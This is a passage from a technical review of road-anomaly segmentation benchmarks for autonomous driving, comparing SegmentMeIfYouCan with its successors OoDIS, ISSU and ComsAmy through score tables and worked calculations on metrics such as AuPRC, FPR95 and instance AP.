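Chan and colleagues said their datasets were "still not even close to sufficient" to represent every type of anomaly. They also said that the benchmark cannot certify a system as fit for the road, and that certification would need at least a larger dataset.

A short calculation shows why size matters. Suppose a detector finds all 388 obstacles in the obstacle track. If it misses a share $p$ of such obstacles in general, and each obstacle is an independent trial, the chance of this perfect result is $(1-p)^{388}$. That chance stays above 5% as long as

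$$p < 1 - 0.05^{1/388} \approx 0.8\%$$

A detector that misses one obstacle in 130 could therefore still get a perfect score. The real uncertainty is larger because the obstacles come from only a few roads, so they are not independent.

The obstacle track is also limited geographically. The team photographed all the obstacles in Switzerland and Germany, so a high score is weak evidence about roads elsewhere, and adding more images from the same places would not change that. They considered the anomaly track's coverage good because its images come from the web.

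*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-safety datasets, criticises the 2019 RoadAnomaly dataset for its small size, its mixed web images and its single label for all anomalies. The criticism still largely applies to RoadAnomaly21. It has better labels and a void category, but only 100 images, also from the web, and it gives a cow and a jet ski the same label.

### OoDIS: a separate label for each object

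*OoDIS*, which went online in June 2024, relabels 787 existing test images so that every anomalous object has its own outline. Of these images, 100 come from the anomaly track, 412 from the obstacle track (including the 85 taken at night and in extreme weather) and 275 from Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Matthias Rottmann from the SegmentMeIfYouCan team also worked on *OoDIS*.

The new labels separate many objects that the old ones merged. In the anomaly track, 262 connected regions became 739 objects, and some images contain several dozen sheep. In the obstacle track, the number rose from 388 to 557, but this comparison is misleading because the new count covers 85 more images. If those images have as many obstacles each as the original 327, they account for about 100 of the 169 additional objects.

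A detector tested on OoDIS must submit a separate mask, with a confidence value, for each object it finds. *Prior2Former* (2025), which presents one such detector, explains how these masks are matched to true objects. A mask counts as correct if its IoU with a true object is above 0.5 and it is the most confident mask for that object. All other masks are false positives. Lowering the minimum confidence step by step gives a precision-recall curve for objects, and the area under it is the instance AP. The main score averages this area over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

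Suppose ten overlapping sheep each cover 1,000 pixels. In the 2021 labels they form one region of 10,000 pixels. One detector marks the flock as a single mask, and another outlines each sheep. Both flag exactly the same pixels, so both get a perfect component F1. Under instance scoring, the single mask has an IoU of only

$$\frac{1{,}000}{10{,}000} = 0.1$$

with each sheep. It therefore counts as one false positive and ten misses, while the other detector finds all ten. Component scores cannot separate these two detectors, although only the second would let a car follow each animal.

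The table compares pixel-level and instance scores in percent. UGainS takes its anomaly scores from a version of RbA and uses the Segment Anything Model to outline objects, so its pixel-level figures are RbA's. *SAFe*, from September 2026, models what familiar image features look like and gives high scores to unlikely ones. It then groups the scores with a newer version of the Segment Anything Model.

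| Detector | Anomaly AuPRC | Anomaly instance AP | Obstacle AuPRC | Obstacle instance AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 88.7 | 4.8 | 93.3 | 17.2 |
| UGainS | 94.5 (RbA) | 11.4 | 95.1 (RbA) | 27.2 |
| SAFe | 95.9 | 17.7 | 95.5 | 41.7 |

The order stays the same, but the scores are far lower. Some of the gap comes from the strict thresholds. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, SAFe reaches 26.3% on anomalies and 66.7% on obstacles. The night and snow images may also lower the obstacle scores. But both columns use the same 100 anomaly images, so finding anomalous pixels is much easier than separating the objects.

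UGainS's lead over Mask2Anomaly also comes from small objects. *OoDIS* reports an instance AP of 8.5% for UGainS and 1.3% for Mask2Anomaly on objects below 1,000 pixels. On objects above 10,000 pixels, Mask2Anomaly leads, 32.2% to 17.4%. The overall ranking weights the three datasets by number of images, so the obstacle images, whose objects are mostly small, make up 52% of it and the anomaly images only 13%.

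OoDIS has a second competition for bounding boxes, the smallest rectangles around each object. UGainS scores 11.1% there and Mask2Anomaly 1.2%. Small pixel errors can affect boxes more than masks, because a thin strip of wrong pixels hardly changes a mask's IoU but can make its box much wider. In December 2024, an entry by Sadia Ilyas led the OoDIS leaderboard with 36.2%. It probably uses an open-vocabulary detector, since Ilyas and colleagues had found such detectors clearly better at this task.

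Instance AP is more lenient than component F1 in one respect. A false detection does not lower AP if its confidence is below that of every correct detection, whereas every false component lowers F1. UGainS predicts 12.4 boxes per image, although the images contain only about 2.2 objects on average. OoDIS therefore reports the number of predictions alongside the scores.

OoDIS says that pixel-level measures and sIoU tend to favour large objects. This is true of pixel-level measures, but component F1 already gives large and small regions the same weight, so the real weakness of sIoU is that it groups objects. The 2021 benchmark did neglect small anomalies by deleting small predictions by default, whereas OoDIS evaluates objects as small as 10 pixels.

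### ISSU: known and unknown objects in the same images

SegmentMeIfYouCan has no training images of its own, and its labels do not separate cars from roads or buildings. A detector may therefore score low because it is bad at finding anomalies, or only because the streets look unlike those in Cityscapes. Even a high score does not show whether the detector still recognises ordinary cars. ISSU, the dataset of Indian roads by Laskar and colleagues, tests both points.

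It has 3,436 training and 762 validation images that show only known objects. Besides the 980 single test images, it has 1,140 labelled frames from 103 dashcam clips. The test labels cover anomalies as well as the 19 Cityscapes classes. Seven annotators trained until they agreed with the Cityscapes labels 95% of the time, then spent two months on the test labels.

RoadAnomaly21 treats the rickshaw as an anomaly, but in ISSU, Laskar and colleagues label auto-rickshaws void because they are so common in India. This avoids the argument over whether a rickshaw is a kind of car, but ISSU therefore does not test how a detector handles such a common vehicle.

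#### Results on the road

Researchers can use the training images to train the same detector once on Cityscapes and once on Indian streets, then test both versions on the same pictures. The table shows each detector's average precision on the single images when only the road counts, next to its score on the obstacle track. RbA, UNO and EAM use OoD data.

| Detector | Obstacle track | ISSU, trained on ISSU | ISSU, trained on Cityscapes |
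|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.1% | 95.8% | 76.1% |
| UNO | 93.2% | 94.0% | 66.3% |
| EAM | 92.9% | 95.6% | 61.4% |
| PixOOD | 88.9% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| SAFe | 95.5% | 95.8% | 93.8% |

With matching training data, all five methods do at least as well here as on the obstacle track. The losses of RbA, UNO and EAM therefore come from training on streets unlike the Indian ones, not from harder obstacles. PixOOD and SAFe lose little, probably because both rely on general image features that were not retrained for Cityscapes. Among the versions trained on Cityscapes, PixOOD ranks second here, though it is last of the five on the obstacle track.

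Training on matching data does not help every detector. Mask2Anomaly has an average precision of 48.9% after training on ISSU and 63.3% after training on Cityscapes, and the reason is unclear.

#### Results on the whole scene

Scoring the whole image gives a different picture. Each cell shows average precision and FPR95 in percent.

| Detector | Anomaly track | ISSU, trained on ISSU | ISSU, trained on Cityscapes |
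|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 96.3 / 2.0 | 71.4 / 3.0 | 55.5 / 92.9 |
| RbA | 94.5 / 4.6 | 79.1 / 3.9 | 56.4 / 80.7 |
| EAM | 93.8 / 4.1 | 76.8 / 4.2 | 54.5 / 95.4 |
| SAFe | 95.9 / 4.1 | 58.8 / 17.7 | 32.1 / 16.9 |
| PixOOD | 68.9 / 54.3 | 20.3 / 39.4 | 11.4 / 73.7 |

The average precisions look like a collapse, but they are not directly comparable with those on the anomaly track. Anomalies make up 13.83% of all pixels there and only 2.18% in ISSU's single images. A detector that finds 95% of the anomalous pixels and wrongly flags 3% of the normal ones would have a precision of

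$$\frac{0.95 \times 13.83}{0.95 \times 13.83 + 0.03 \times 82.17} \approx 84\%$$

on the anomaly track, but

$$\frac{0.95 \times 2.18}{0.95 \times 2.18 + 0.03 \times 89.60} \approx 44\%$$

on ISSU. FPR95 does not depend on how rare anomalies are, and with matching training data it stays almost the same for UNO, RbA and EAM. Their lower average precision may therefore be mostly a matter of rarity.

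The rise in FPR95 after training on Cityscapes reflects a real failure to detect some anomalies. At the threshold where UNO flags 5% of the normal pixels, it still finds 79% of the anomalous ones. But some objects score so low that UNO must flag 93% of the normal pixels to reach 95% recall. Laskar and colleagues show examples of anomalies that RbA and UNO miss completely or in part until the threshold is this low.

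The PANIC images from Bonn produce a similar jump in FPR95. ContMAV's FPR95 is 3.8% on the anomaly track and 66.4% on PANIC, although its average precision is slightly higher on PANIC, at 91.7%. Since Bonn looks much like the cities in Cityscapes, unfamiliar streets are probably not the only cause.

The ranking again depends heavily on the measure. When trained on Cityscapes, SAFe has by far the lowest FPR95 of the five methods on ISSU's whole scenes, but its average precision is 23 points lower than UNO's.

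#### Ordinary segmentation and open IoU

ISSU measures ordinary segmentation by the mean IoU over the 19 known classes, then recalculates it with the anomaly detector switched on to get the open IoU. In the open IoU, a road pixel that the detector flags as an anomaly counts as missing road, and if the detector misses part of a tyre and the network labels it "road", that part counts as false road.

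UNO trained on Cityscapes has an ordinary score of 68.1%. At the threshold for 95% recall, its open IoU is 12.0%, because the detector discards nearly everything the network had recognised. At the threshold for 5% false positives, its open IoU is 65.6%, so the car would keep most of its segmentation map and still notice most anomalies. SAFe is ahead of UNO on the obstacle track, but its ordinary score is only 52.7% because it is worse at telling known objects apart, which SegmentMeIfYouCan's scores don't measure.

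#### Cameras, light and component scores

The dashcam frames also come from a different camera. The average precision of RbA, trained on ISSU, falls from 79.1% on the single images to 37.7% on these frames. Anomalies are rarer in the frames, at 1.20% of pixels, which by itself lowers average precision. But FPR95, which doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are, rises from 3.9% to 29.4%, so the detector does perform worse.

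Average precision shows little of the effect of poor light. On the single images, RbA's average precision falls from 79.6% by day to 75.4% in low light, which includes rain and fog, but its FPR95 rises from 3.4% to 74.4%.

Component scores are low even with matching training data. The best F1 on the single images is 41.5% for the road and 27.7% for the whole scene, while Laskar and colleagues report best values of 75.0% on the obstacle track and 60.9% on the anomaly track.

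#### The criticism of older datasets

Laskar and colleagues write that earlier anomaly datasets, including SegmentMeIfYouCan, often show simple settings in clear daylight. The description "simple settings" fits the obstacle track's empty roads but not the anomaly track's varied scenes. "Clear daylight" is too broad, since Chan and colleagues list snow for both tracks and night for the obstacle track. In their own comparison table, Laskar and colleagues describe the obstacle track's conditions as "diverse".

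ISSU is also geographically narrow, since all its images come from India. Its test set of single images comes mainly from the training and validation sets of IDD, an older Indian driving dataset. If a network was trained on IDD, its training data may include some of these test images with their labels.

### ComsAmy: bad weather and more kinds of scene

*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ComsAmy, which extends the anomaly track's approach. It has 468 web images with 48 types of anomaly, compared with 100 images and 26 types in RoadAnomaly21. The scenes include deserts, polar regions and motorways. The weather is clear in 250 images, and the other 218 show rain, night, frost, fog, blizzards or sandstorms.

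The labelling rule fills a gap in the 2021 version, which never defined the main objects of interest. In ComsAmy, an object is an anomaly if it meets three conditions:

- It belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes.
- It is in the driving area or could move into it.
- It is large or heavy enough that hitting it would affect the car.

Other unknown objects are void. A roadside billboard is void because it does not block the road, and a twig because it is too small. A cow in a roadside field would presumably count as an anomaly, since it could walk onto the road. Annotators still have to judge how far away is too far, but they can give a reason for each decision.

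Xia and colleagues use only AuPRC and FPR95. Anomalies cover 13.02% of the pixels, close to the share in RoadAnomaly21, so the AuPRC values are easier to compare with RoadAnomaly21's than those from ISSU are. The table gives the values in percent. RPL adds a small module to an already trained segmentation network and trains only this module to find anomalies.

| Detector | Anomaly track | ComsAmy, clear | ComsAmy, adverse | ComsAmy, all |
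|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 | 32.9 | 19.3 | 25.8 |
| PEBAL | 49.1 | 40.4 | 21.3 | 31.5 |
| RPL | 83.5 | 65.4 | 49.7 | 59.4 |

Mask2Anomaly's AuPRC falls from 88.7% on the anomaly track to 60.7% on all of ComsAmy, and its FPR95 rises from 14.6% to 60.2%. It stays just ahead of RPL in AuPRC, but RPL has a lower FPR95, at 50.7%.

Bad weather explains only part of the decline. RPL scores 18 points lower on the clear images than on the anomaly track, and another 16 points lower in adverse weather. The anomaly-track figure is for a version of RPL with an extra training step, which may explain some of the 18-point drop, since that step added about 5 points on the 2019 RoadAnomaly images. The new objects and landscapes probably explain much of the rest.

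Even the second drop may not be entirely due to weather, because the clear and adverse images show different objects in different places. A better test would photograph the same obstacle on the same road in sun and in rain. Xia and colleagues also report that detectors performed better at night and in frost and fog than in sandstorms, blizzards and rain, but these groups average only 36 images each.

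The paper also proposes a training method that uses generated objects and blends them into street images more carefully. This method raises Mask2Anomaly's score on the whole test to 64.8%, but a gap of about 20 points remains between clear and adverse weather.

Their main criticism is that existing benchmarks focus on clear weather. This is partly fair, since the 2021 paper lists no fog or sandstorms for either main test set, but it is too broad for this benchmark. Chan and colleagues had collected the 85 night and extreme-weather images in 2021, and the comparison table by Xia and colleagues lists frost and night for the obstacle track. For the anomaly track, the table lists only clear weather, although the 2021 paper also mentions snow. The table also repeats the 2021 table's mistaken count of 373 images for the Fishyscapes validation set, so it seems to draw partly on that table.

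### What single images leave out

A car sees an obstacle many times as it approaches, and it matters when the detector first notices it. Suppose a car at 50 km/h passes through ten points between 50 and 5 metres from a box, at intervals of 5 metres. One detector finds the box at the five farthest points, and another at the five nearest. If each image counts separately, both have a recall of 50%. With one second to react and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs

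$$13.9 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \cdot 7} \approx 28 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. The first detector gives enough warning, and the second does not.

The obstacle track could not measure when a detector first finds each object, since it has only a few images of each scene. With about ten labelled frames from each clip, ISSU could be used to measure this, but its published scores pool the frames and so leave out the timing.

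Images also contain no direct measurement of distance. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), a dataset of lidar scans and camera images, argues that three-dimensional information is essential for judging anomalies on the road. This may be an overstatement, because on a flat road software can estimate an object's distance from where it touches the ground. But none of the SegmentMeIfYouCan scores test this estimate, and a detector could mark every pixel of a box on the road even if the car's estimate of its distance is wrong.

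Lidar makes distance easier to measure but does not solve detection. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) combined lidar with eight cameras and reduced FPR95 on STU from 34.9% to 10.6%. Only 87,499 of the 194 million measured points belong to anomalies, so at the threshold that detects 95% of anomalous points, the system still flags about 250 normal points for each anomalous one it finds.

### Which design choices survived

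The three successors use real photographs, and none returned to pasted or simulated test objects. All of them also define known objects by the 19 Cityscapes classes and use a void label. They differ more on what to score:

| 2021 choice | OoDIS | ISSU | ComsAmy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring only the road | kept for the obstacle images | one of four evaluations | dropped |
| Pixel-level AuPRC and FPR95 | dropped | kept | kept |
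| Scoring connected regions | replaced by single objects | kept as an extra measure | dropped |
| Free choice of training data | mostly kept | fixed training sets for comparison | kept |

OoDIS runs most like the original benchmark. Its test labels are private, and teams submit predictions to a public competition. However, it no longer keeps the tracks strictly separate, because its main ranking averages results from all three image sources.

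Laskar and colleagues released ISSU with its labels and scoring code, so researchers can tune their methods to the test images. The same photographs can be used for both road and whole-scene evaluations, so ISSU doesn't need separate image collections.
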